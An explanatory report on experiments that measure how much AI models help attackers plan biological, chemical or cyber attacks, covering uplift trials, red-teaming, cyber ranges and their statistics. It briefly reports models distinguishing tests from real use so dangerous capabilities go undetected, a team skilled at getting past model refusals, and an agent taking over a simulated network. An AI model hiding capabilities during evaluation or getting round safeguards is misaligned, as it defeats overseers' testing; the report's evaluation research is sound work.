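# Reporting and Ethics of Experiments That Measure AI-Assisted Attack Capability

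## What these experiments measure and why their results matter

Experiments on AI-assisted attack capability measure how much an AI system would help someone prepare a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI companies run them on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes, non-profits and university groups run them too. The experiments test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some test agents, which are the same models given tools so they can work through a long task on a computer without a person typing every step.

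All of these experiments address how much more an attacker could do with an AI model than without it. Researchers call this difference uplift, meaning the improvement in task performance that AI access causes. Uplift depends partly on what the attacker could do without the model. A model that can recite a microbiology textbook adds little for an attacker who owns the textbook, while a mediocre model might add a lot for someone who would otherwise have given up in the first week.

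### The basic terms

Uplift is easiest to see on a harmless task. Suppose a regulator worries that AI assistants will encourage untrained people to repair their own gas boilers. Watching people try would be dangerous, so researchers recruit sixty people who have never repaired anything and give each of them a broken coffee machine. They draw lots. Thirty people get the internet and an AI assistant, and thirty get only the internet. After two hours, 21 people with the assistant and 12 people without it have a machine that brews coffee (the numbers are invented). The success rates are 70% and 40%, so

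uplift = 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points.

This is a human uplift study, an experiment that compares people with AI access to people without it, usually by random assignment. The thirty people without the assistant are the control arm. Without them, the 70% would mean very little, because the machines might have been easy to fix without AI. The primary outcome, the one result that the researchers name in advance as the test of the main question, is whether the machine works after two hours. They could also have measured correct diagnoses or repair time, and the assistant would probably have looked better on some measures than on others. The name "uplift study" suggests that AI helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it a misnomer because some of the studies find no improvement from AI. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies.

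The coffee machine is a proxy task, a harmless task that researchers choose because it requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. Biology tests also use proxy tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory exercise in which an OpenAI model worked on three benign organisms instead of dangerous ones.

How good a proxy is depends on the threat model, an explicit account of who the attacker is, what they want, and which steps and resources they need. For the boiler, the threat model might describe an untrained landlord with cheap tools who wants to avoid a call-out fee and has to find the fault, buy a part, fit it and relight the boiler. The coffee machine covers finding the fault and fitting the part, but not whether any shop will sell him a gas valve. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the general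 point that a study finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

Elicitation is the effort researchers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompting, tools or the removal of safeguards for testing. If the assistant refuses to discuss repairs, or if nobody tells the participants that it can read photographs, the trial will understate what the model could do for a more patient user. The model itself may also cause some of the shortfall. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

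### Four designs

Question benchmarks are the cheapest design. Researchers give the model a fixed set of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, often comparing its score with that of human experts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that Claude went within a year from below the experts' score to comfortably above it on a benchmark about troubleshooting virology experiments. Scores have risen so fast that many benchmarks no longer separate a new model from an old one. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows models approaching the perfect score on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests in this field. A low score is fairly reassuring if researchers made a decent effort to draw out the model's abilities, because a model can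 hardly provide information it lacks. A high score is harder to interpret because it compares the model with an expert, whereas uplift depends on what a novice would have managed with a search engine, and on whether the novice can ask the right questions and act on the answers. Researchers can close part of that gap by having people take the benchmark. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much a language model improved novices' performance on existing benchmarks, with ten people from fields such as philosophy and English on the written questions and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds on the programming tasks.

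In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. They question the model at length, try to get harmful help from it, and judge how good that help is. An expert can follow up on a vague answer and notice a danger that no benchmark question covers. Outside testers may combine red-teaming with benchmarks and checks of the safeguards, and their findings can change a product before release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from late October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with its outer filters switched off, that rarely refused a set of requests it should have refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them (the versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout). Such a finding is useful whatever the uplift, but it does not measure uplift. Paskov and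 colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure that a reliable causal estimate needs. An expert who knows what to ask, and which answers to discard, may also get far more out of a model than the novice in the threat model would.

Human uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic, participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. However, the groups were small. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each had 8 to 10 people, and that Anthropic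 was the only one of seven developers to have run a trial of this kind.

A written plan also doesn't show that someone can make a weapon. When Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures, it saw no evidence of uplift, partly because everybody did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to settle much either way, and Anthropic concluded only that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the later Active Site trial, in which 153 mostly novice participants worked in a laboratory, 77 with language models and 76 with the internet alone. Studies like these come closest to measuring uplift directly, but each result applies only to the models, people and tasks tested, and researchers have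 to recruit new participants to test a newer model.

Experiments on cyber attacks can be run without human participants, because an AI agent can carry out the whole task itself. Researchers build a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, and let the agent attack it. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic model attacked a simulated company network in a 32-step exercise, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. This design also measures partial progress, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones. Results also depend on how much computation the model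 is allowed. The institute allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit.

This result may not carry over to an attack on a real company. The network had no active defenders and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) criticises existing exercises for their small networks and fixed attack paths. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded in 41 to 100% of attempts on undefended ranges, and proposes adding AI defenders that respond during the attack. Failures can also mislead. Claude Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, which concerned industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so the result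 reveals little about its skill with industrial systems.

The agent design also has no control arm. The 20 hours is an estimate of human effort, and nobody in the experiment attacked the network without AI. The uplift might amount to a few days saved for a skilled intruder, while nearly everything the agent achieves could count as uplift for a novice who would have got nowhere alone. That holds only if the novice can supply clear directions and a way into the network, as the testers did.

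### What the results decide

These measurements matter because companies have tied decisions to them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer explains how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Many frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says it will apply stronger safeguards.

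Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, explains both. The lower threshold concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known weapon, and Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to do this. The higher one concerns whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. Both thresholds are about uplift, but for different attackers, so a trial with novices bears mainly on the lower one.

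Evidence can change a release without proving uplift. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education, and Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year for similar reasons. Under this standard, a small study that finds no uplift carries limited weight, since it may have been too small to detect any. Developers therefore also have to rely on judgement. In *Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 system card (or model report, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests), Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

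OpenAI's framework uses the labels High and Critical, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows how a test score feeds into one of them. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the scores on a set of questions about biological risk:

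| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct, with refusals earning no credit | 63.3% | 78.3% |

Since the weights are identical, most of the 15-point gap presumably comes from refusals. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate what the safety training might be hiding. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the indicative mark of 80% for High. Its unadjusted score falls just short of that mark. After the adjustment, the model cleared the mark on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating, one level below Critical. Only organisations that OpenAI approves can use the model. OpenAI says the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm. For biology, the addendum lists question sets and prediction tasks but no human uplift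 study.

Governments have begun to rely on this evidence too. Paskov and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations.

### Why the details are hard to publish

Readers often cannot check a claim about uplift because they cannot find out how the researchers arrived at it. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model reports can leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise. Of the 16 studies that came up in the interviews, three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

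Withholding some of these details protects nobody, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of participants or the length of the session. Other details are harder to publish, because the material that makes a result checkable can also create an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The researchers could publish everything about the coffee machine experiment. If they had tested boiler repair itself, a marking scheme precise enough to grade the work would almost be a repair manual, and the next amateur could learn what to avoid from a list of the participants' most common mistakes. Anthropic's graders used a rubric that covers the key steps in acquiring a biological weapon. Publishing it would let an outside biologist judge whether a higher score really meant a more dangerous plan, but it would also give an attacker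 the list of steps.

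## What makes a comparison between attackers with and without AI fair

A comparison used to measure uplift is fair only if AI access is the sole difference between the groups. Skill, time, attempts, tools, incentives and scoring have to match. If one of them doesn't, its effect gets mixed with the effect of AI, and nobody can tell this from the final percentages.

### Stating the difference as a number

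Many trials end in a success or a failure for each participant, so researchers compare two proportions. If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ is the share who succeed without it, then

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Statisticians use "risk" for the probability of any outcome, including a good one such as a working coffee machine. In the invented repair trial, success rates of 70% and 40% give a risk difference of 30 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.75.

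The ratio and the difference can leave very different impressions. If AI raised a success rate from 1% to 2%, the ratio would be 2, which sounds more dramatic than the 1.75 in the coffee machine case, but the difference would be only one percentage point. Among 1,000 people who tried, AI would add 10 successes, compared with 300 in the coffee machine case. The difference therefore shows more directly how many extra attacks might succeed, as long as the success rate without AI is about the same in the trial as among real attackers. The ratio also can't be calculated when nobody in the control arm succeeds, because that would require dividing by zero. This often happens with hard tasks, so it is best to report the raw counts along with both figures.

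### What has to match

The most obvious mistake is to compare groups that differ in skill. Suppose novices fix the coffee machine 40% of the time and hobbyists 80% of the time, and the assistant makes no difference to either. If half of the AI group are hobbyists and everyone in the control group is a novice, the groups will score 60% and 40%, an apparent uplift of 20 percentage points. This can easily happen when people choose their own group. Random assignment balances skill on average, although in a small trial most of the hobbyists can still end up in one group by chance.

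A trial that recruits people unfamiliar with chatbots may understate what a practised user could do, even if the groups with and without AI match perfectly. A practitioner at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used an AI system would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning about it.

Extra time favours whichever group receives it, and even when both groups have the same time limit, its length can affect the result. An assistant that mainly saves reading time may look powerful after an hour but nearly useless after a month, when the control group has caught up on its reading. Both results could be correct, but they apply to attackers with different amounts of time.

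In a fair comparison, both groups have the same tools except for the AI. If the AI group also gets paid journal access or analysis software, the trial measures the combined effect and will usually overstate the AI's contribution. It will usually understate that contribution if the AI group loses its ordinary internet access, since a real attacker would have both the AI and the internet.

Incentives are harder to keep equal because people react to the group they are assigned to. Someone who signed up to try a new AI system and got a search engine may give up early, which lowers the control group's score and inflates the measured uplift. Paying everyone a bonus for success makes people try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly, which shrinks the measured uplift.

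Graders can bias the result in either direction if they know who had AI. Some may be impressed by a polished answer, and others may mark it down because they suspect a machine wrote it. Using a different panel for each group can also bias the result, since one panel may be stricter.

Unequal attempts can produce the most striking false result. Suppose each try at a task succeeds 20% of the time, whether or not the person has AI. Someone with one try has a 20% chance. Someone with five independent tries fails overall only if all five fail, so

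chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.33 = 67%

A study that gave the control group one try and the AI group five would report a risk difference of 47 points and a risk ratio of 3.4, although AI had contributed nothing. The false ratio keeps growing with the number of tries:

| Tries allowed to the AI group | Chance of at least one success | Apparent risk ratio against one try |
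|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 67% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 89% | 4.5 |

Repeat attempts by the same person usually add less than independent attempts would, because someone who has misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again. The gain also depends on recognising which attempt worked. Brewing coffee shows whether a coffee machine works, but an attacker with five written plans may not know which is best.

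Researchers should equalise only the conditions they set, not the differences the AI causes. If both groups have two hours and the assistant is so quick that its users have time for a second try, the second try is part of the uplift and should be counted. Time that participants lose to refusals or wrong answers also belongs in the result, at least when the aim is to measure the model as the public can use it.

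### Two studies without an internet-only group

Two early experiments from 2023 gave AI to every participant. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four and spent one hour asking chatbots to guide them towards a virus that could cause a pandemic. Each group had GPT-4, limited to 25 questions, and several other chatbots, and the students could use search engines on their own devices. The groups obtained four candidate viruses and general advice on how someone might acquire them. The paper concluded that language models would make such agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

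The exercise showed, without needing a control group, that chatbots in 2023 would discuss these subjects with non-scientists. The claim about access does need a control group, because students with only search engines might have found the same four names within the hour, or might have spent it struggling with technical papers. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risks earlier in the course, so they knew more than a typical beginner. Soice and colleagues were open about much of this. In their methods section, they call the work a qualitative classroom exercise, without pre-registration or detailed records, and say that the three groups were its only form of replication. They published because they found the results worrying enough to justify countermeasures.

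The second experiment compared two versions of the same model. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, pretended to be terrorists who wanted a historical influenza virus. The researchers chose a virus that would probably fail to spread today because most people have some immunity to its descendants. They told everyone to put openly malicious questions to both the ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version with its safeguards trained away, and 11 of the 17 followed that instruction closely. Everyone could also search the web.

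The ordinary version of the model almost always refused, and the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant said the altered version was much more useful. None of them gathered enough information in one to three hours to obtain the virus, though one came very close. When participants had missed something, the researchers asked the altered model themselves and found that it could supply the missing information. This gives some indication of what a knowledgeable user could get from the model, but it was also an extra attempt by people who already knew what to look for.

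The hackathon was designed to test the effect of removing safeguards, and it is reasonable evidence on that question. It can't show whether the altered model was more useful than a search engine, and critics focused on this limitation. Some predicted that people with Google alone would have done better than people with Llama 2, which made frequent errors. Another commenter expected a search-only group to make no progress. Critics also pointed out that a real attacker could buy textbooks, take a course or pay a biologist to explain things, so even a search-only group with three hours would poorly represent an attacker without AI.

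A co-author accepted part of the criticism, writing that the paper did not really answer whether current open models were worse than internet search and that a control study could be useful. The team's main concern was future, more capable models, and it revised the manuscript to say so more clearly. That concern may well be sound, but it rests on a forecast of AI progress, which the hackathon did not test.

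Critics also objected that the team had further trained the altered model on virology papers, which might have made it unusually knowledgeable. According to Gopal and colleagues, the extra training did not appreciably improve the model.

### RAND's comparison of fifteen teams

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) included internet-only teams in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from RAND, an American policy research organisation. They asked teams of three to play non-state attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had its own attacker, aim, location and resources. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a language model that the report calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. The researchers randomly assigned these twelve main teams to scenarios and types of access.

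Much of the design follows the rules for a matched comparison. Every team had seven weeks and at most 80 hours per member. The suggested mix was one strategist, one person with relevant biology experience and one with experience of language models. Teams could use only English-language sources, and could not use the dark web or printed material. These limits made the teams less like real attackers, but they applied equally to teams with and without AI.

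Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first gave scores on their own, then met for two days, heard the reasons for the lowest and highest scores of each plan, and scored again. The biologists judged biological feasibility and the security experts judged operational feasibility. RAND combined the two in a viability score:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

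This is the geometric mean, which lowers the score of a plan that is strong on one side and very weak on the other. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it almost 2.9.

The viability scores of the twelve main teams were:

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
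| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the four teams without one. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). For each model separately, the teams' scores did not differ significantly from those of the teams with only the internet. The experts judged every plan too flawed to be the basis for an effective attack.

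The RAND study by Mouton and colleagues makes it unlikely that the language models of summer 2023 gave a very large benefit to teams planning a biological attack, but it could have missed a moderate one. RAND estimated that, with so few teams, the study could detect a change of about one point, and that it would have needed ten times as many teams to establish a difference of 0.22. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published scores, runs from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The results are therefore less decisive than Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond the models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a separate experiment with biology experts and students, reported "at most a mild uplift".

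Refusals make the null result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary search, and one team said it was hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to work to get answers and then check them, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. The comparison handled refusals correctly as a test of these products with their safeguards in place, since an attacker would have met the same refusals. It is much weaker evidence about the knowledge in the underlying models, because RAND did not test models without safeguards.

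The researchers also added three teams that made the design unbalanced. Two of them had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a model, and their plans ranked lowest and third lowest of all fifteen. No team of similar people worked with only the internet, so these rankings don't show that AI cannot make up for missing expertise. The model could have helped both teams a great deal and still left them near the bottom.

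The third was a team of people skilled at getting past a model's refusals, which RAND brought in after seeing the other teams struggle. It had LLM B and the same scenario as the two inexperienced teams. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the fifteen and nearly double the 2.81 average of the main AI-equipped teams in that scenario. The chat logs and conversations with the team suggested that it did well because its members had read the academic literature diligently and interpreted it well. They had not relied on the model for the central parts of the plan, so the score does not prove that the models were dangerous when used by skilled people.

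Even the team's score is not comparable with the others. The team started and finished later, and only four experts graded its plan. They did not hold the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave the team's score at about 4.7, still the highest in its scenario but no longer the highest in the study.

RAND concluded from these three teams that a team's make-up probably mattered more than whether it had AI. The main results fit this conclusion, since the AI-equipped teams scored between 1.2 points below and 1.2 points above the internet-only team in the same scenario, with no consistent pattern. But each combination of scenario and access had only one main team, so the study cannot separate the effect of the people from the effect of the tool. For example, the internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the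 first page of its plan disputing the premise. Its low score makes AI look better in that scenario, but may have nothing to do with the team's lack of AI.

Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised RAND for announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack when it had tested only planning. He also thought RAND should have named the two models, so that others could check whether the result depended on a particular product. RAND had kept them anonymous because individual examples could give a misleading picture of any one model. Walsh considered the freedom RAND gave its teams a strength, because results from varied plans generalise better than results from one fixed task. But that freedom also made the plans harder to compare. Mouton and colleagues report that some teams aimed lower than others because they judged the objective out of reach.

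### A simulated attack with no human group

The UK AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack exercise has no human comparison group, only an estimate that a person would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the institute later reported 6 of 10. These results are strong evidence of capability, at least on an undefended network, because no person chose the agent's individual steps. The exercise also allows a fair comparison between AI models, because testers can give every model the same network and compute budget.

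With only ten runs each, an increase from 3 successes to 6 does not by itself show that the success rate rose. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37.

In the formulas above, the test provides p₁ but not p₀. The 20 hours cannot replace p₀ because it is an estimate of time, and p₀ is a success rate. Without p₀, readers cannot tell whether the agent raises or lowers an attacker's success rate, because the institute's measurements are consistent with either. If 90% of skilled intruders would complete the exercise given 20 hours, handing the job to an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would lower their success rate by 30 points, though it might save them days of work. If no novice would ever complete it, the risk difference would be 60 points, provided that a novice could set up and direct the agent as well as the institute's testers did.

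The number of attempts is another mismatch. If each run succeeded independently 30% of the time, five runs would give an 83% chance of at least one success. An attacker who can afford the computation and doesn't mind being noticed may care more about the 83%, but one who has to stay hidden may get only one try. A fair comparison would have to give people the same number of tries under the same conditions, and the 20-hour figure doesn't measure how often people fail.

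### What practitioners struggle to keep equal

Research teams that recruit both groups run into problems that rarely appear in their published results. To learn about these problems, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run, or were running, at least one human uplift study of a language model. They began with researchers who had published studies and asked each interviewee to suggest others. They contacted 53 people and interviewed the 16 who agreed, in July and August 2025. Two researchers independently labelled the themes in each transcript.

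The 16 studies discussed in the interviews ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and all but one were randomised trials. Six concerned biology, and seven looked at misuse by an attacker. The interviews are good evidence of which problems researchers meet, but they can't show how often each problem occurs or how much it changes a result. Fourteen of the 16 people interviewed worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. RAND also led the interview study, and Ella Guest, who co-wrote it, had worked on the RAND experiment described above.

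The practitioners found it difficult to decide what the control group should have. Some studies allow basic internet search, some allow software without AI, and others provide human experts. Each choice changes what the uplift means. One interviewee cited studies of AI coding assistants, whose users already had editors that completed lines of code. The measured benefit depends on whether the control group keeps that feature. Internet-only control groups now present the same difficulty, since a search engine that puts an AI-written summary above its results gives the control group some AI. A team can turn the summaries off for a cleaner comparison, but then the control group has fewer resources than an ordinary person at home.

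People in the control group may also use AI when they are not supposed to, which researchers call contamination. One practitioner contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably couldn't get hold of the drug. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. In the coffee machine trial, suppose a fifth of the control group secretly uses the assistant and benefits as much as the AI group does. The control group's success rate rises to

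0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%

and the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 24. The bias makes AI look less helpful than it is, which is the more worrying direction for a safety test. Participants can also blur the groups by talking to each other and passing on what the AI told them. Short sessions in a supervised room limit both problems, at the cost of looking less like the weeks or months of work that a real attack would involve.

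The AI may change while the study is running. A practitioner preparing a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, although it was nominally the same model, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. The practitioner said that researchers who missed such an update over three months would be "comparing apples and oranges". If the update reaches everyone in the AI group at the same stage of their work, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the AI group has in effect received two different treatments.

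Participants in an uplift study nearly always know whether they have AI because, unlike many drugs, a conversation with a capable chatbot has no convincing placebo. Those who have it may work harder because they expect to succeed, or may trust a wrong answer that they would have checked had they found it on a website. Researchers can still hide the groups from graders and data analysts, which protects the scoring from bias but doesn't remove the effect of participants' own expectations.

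Whether those expectations spoil the result depends on what the study is meant to measure. A real attacker would know that he was using AI, and any confidence or carelessness this caused would affect his chances of success. A study of what AI access does to attackers should therefore probably include these effects, but one meant to isolate the model's capability should exclude them. Paskov and colleagues add that expectations also make studies harder to compare, because two teams may describe the same model to their participants in very different ways.

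## Why the experiments need so much expert time

Besides keeping the groups equal, the people running an uplift study have to choose a task, check that it works, keep participants safe while they try it, judge what they produce and decide how much to publish. For the coffee machine trial, one experienced repairer could do most of this in a day or two. A study of biological attacks needs virologists, people with laboratory experience and people who understand how attackers operate, and few specialists have more than one of these kinds of expertise.

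### From a threat model to a working task

Researchers need to define the threat model first because the participants, the equipment and the measure of success all depend on it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. If the attacker is a lone amateur who wants to cause a public disturbance, researchers might record whether each participant finishes the procedure with poor equipment. If the attacker wants to poison particular people, researchers might measure how much of a harmless substitute each participant produces. A biologist alone can't judge which attacker is more realistic, and a company may have nobody who can. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about the plans and intentions of threat actors.

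Specialists then have to find a task that resembles the dangerous work but stays safe if a beginner makes any of the likely mistakes. The task must also be hard enough that few people manage it without AI, because a control group that nearly always succeeds leaves little room to measure uplift. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that finding a task both realistic and hard enough would require testing candidate procedures on large numbers of volunteers. They suggest starting with a realistic procedure and making it harder, for example by shortening the time limit.

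Their own pilot took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. The ten participants were employees there who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. They had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed could try once more.

Even a study with ten participants needed a lot of support. A technician first carried out the whole procedure to check that the materials worked, and an ethics board reviewed the plans. Staff watched the participants for safety, a specialist helped anyone who got stuck, and chemists tested the final samples. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing, reviewing, running and interpreting such a study takes weeks to months, too long to repeat for every new model. Staff without expert training can recruit participants,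 keep time and record what happens, but they can't tell whether a beginner is about to do something dangerous.

Early trials also changed the design. The first volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. They also found it distracting, so the researchers switched to o1. The final results were:

| | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
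|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on all three measures, but only by one or two people. With five people in each group, the gap would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test.

The specialists helped stuck participants in both groups so that everyone would get as far as possible, which may have let some people succeed who would otherwise have failed. The researchers therefore warn against treating the control group's success rate as what novices would achieve alone. They recommend dividing future tasks into independent segments, so that someone who fails the first can still attempt the second. Staff could then supply fresh materials for the next segment instead of giving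 hints.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that these studies should aim to describe how people use AI rather than to reach statistical significance. This makes sense for discovering problems like the red button, but a company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold needs a rough estimate of the uplift, which a study of ten people can't provide. The researchers also propose that several organisations share the cost of a large study and turn its findings into cheaper tests for later models. After its own eight-person pilot, Anthropic took the first of these steps by co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

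### Setting a human baseline

Studies done on a computer need no laboratory supervision, and questions with fixed answers need much less grading. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks. Experts had already done much of the work when they wrote the questions. Ten of the novices answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. The other 47 worked on programming and design tasks, usually doing one long task each, either with or without the models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the written questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

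Novices are fairly cheap to hire. The researchers paid $28 an hour for the written questions and $50 for the programming tasks. If every participant had used all the time allowed, they would have worked about 1,240 hours in total and earned roughly $44,000. MCNAIR puts the pay of scientists who combine biology and machine learning at $150 to $250 an hour, so the same hours would cost between $186,000 and $310,000.

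Non-specialists can also run the sessions. In one study, the staff who collected the data had no access to most of the correct answers and saw no results until data collection was finished, so they could hardly give hints.

Access to language models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are

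odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the probability of getting it right. An accuracy of 5% gives odds of 0.053 and 17% gives odds of 0.205, a ratio of about 3.9 (the rounded percentages explain most of the gap from 4.16). The accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold, or 12 percentage points. That is still a large uplift.

The 13-hour virology task was the only benchmark on which AI didn't help. Participants scored 58% without it and 53% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of using a model to search the literature. They had also left a required part out of the instructions for the final subtask, and had to drop three of its ten marking criteria. A trial run with a virologist might have caught the omission before 15 people attempted the task.

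For four of the benchmarks, the researchers could compare the novices with experts who had no AI. Novices with AI did better on three of them, including a test of virology troubleshooting (28% against the experts' 22%) and one about handling human pathogens (41% against 31%). The experts did better on the fourth, a molecular biology test (33% against 25%). However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. This weakens the comparison with experts but not the uplift estimate, because both groups of novices had the same limits. The novices attempted 140 questions from the three tests named here. One person would need 35 to 70 hours to answer them all at the experts' pace, and 210 hours at the novices' limit, which helps explain why few studies give experts that much time.

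On many tasks, the language models did better alone than the novices did with their help. The models scored 49% on the molecular biology test, and the assisted novices scored 25%. On a broader set of biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. The main exception was a set of difficult short-answer questions, on which the assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

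Because of this gap, researchers who use written questions should also report the model's score when it answers alone, which takes almost no expert time to measure once the questions exist. This score is less informative about laboratory work, where somebody still has to handle the equipment.

### Scoring open-ended work

Graders have no answer key for a written plan for a biological attack, because two different plans can both be workable and a single wrong step can ruin a plan that looks excellent to a non-specialist. Companies can outsource recruitment and grading, but the graders still have to be experts. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic found participants for its earlier planning trial through two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

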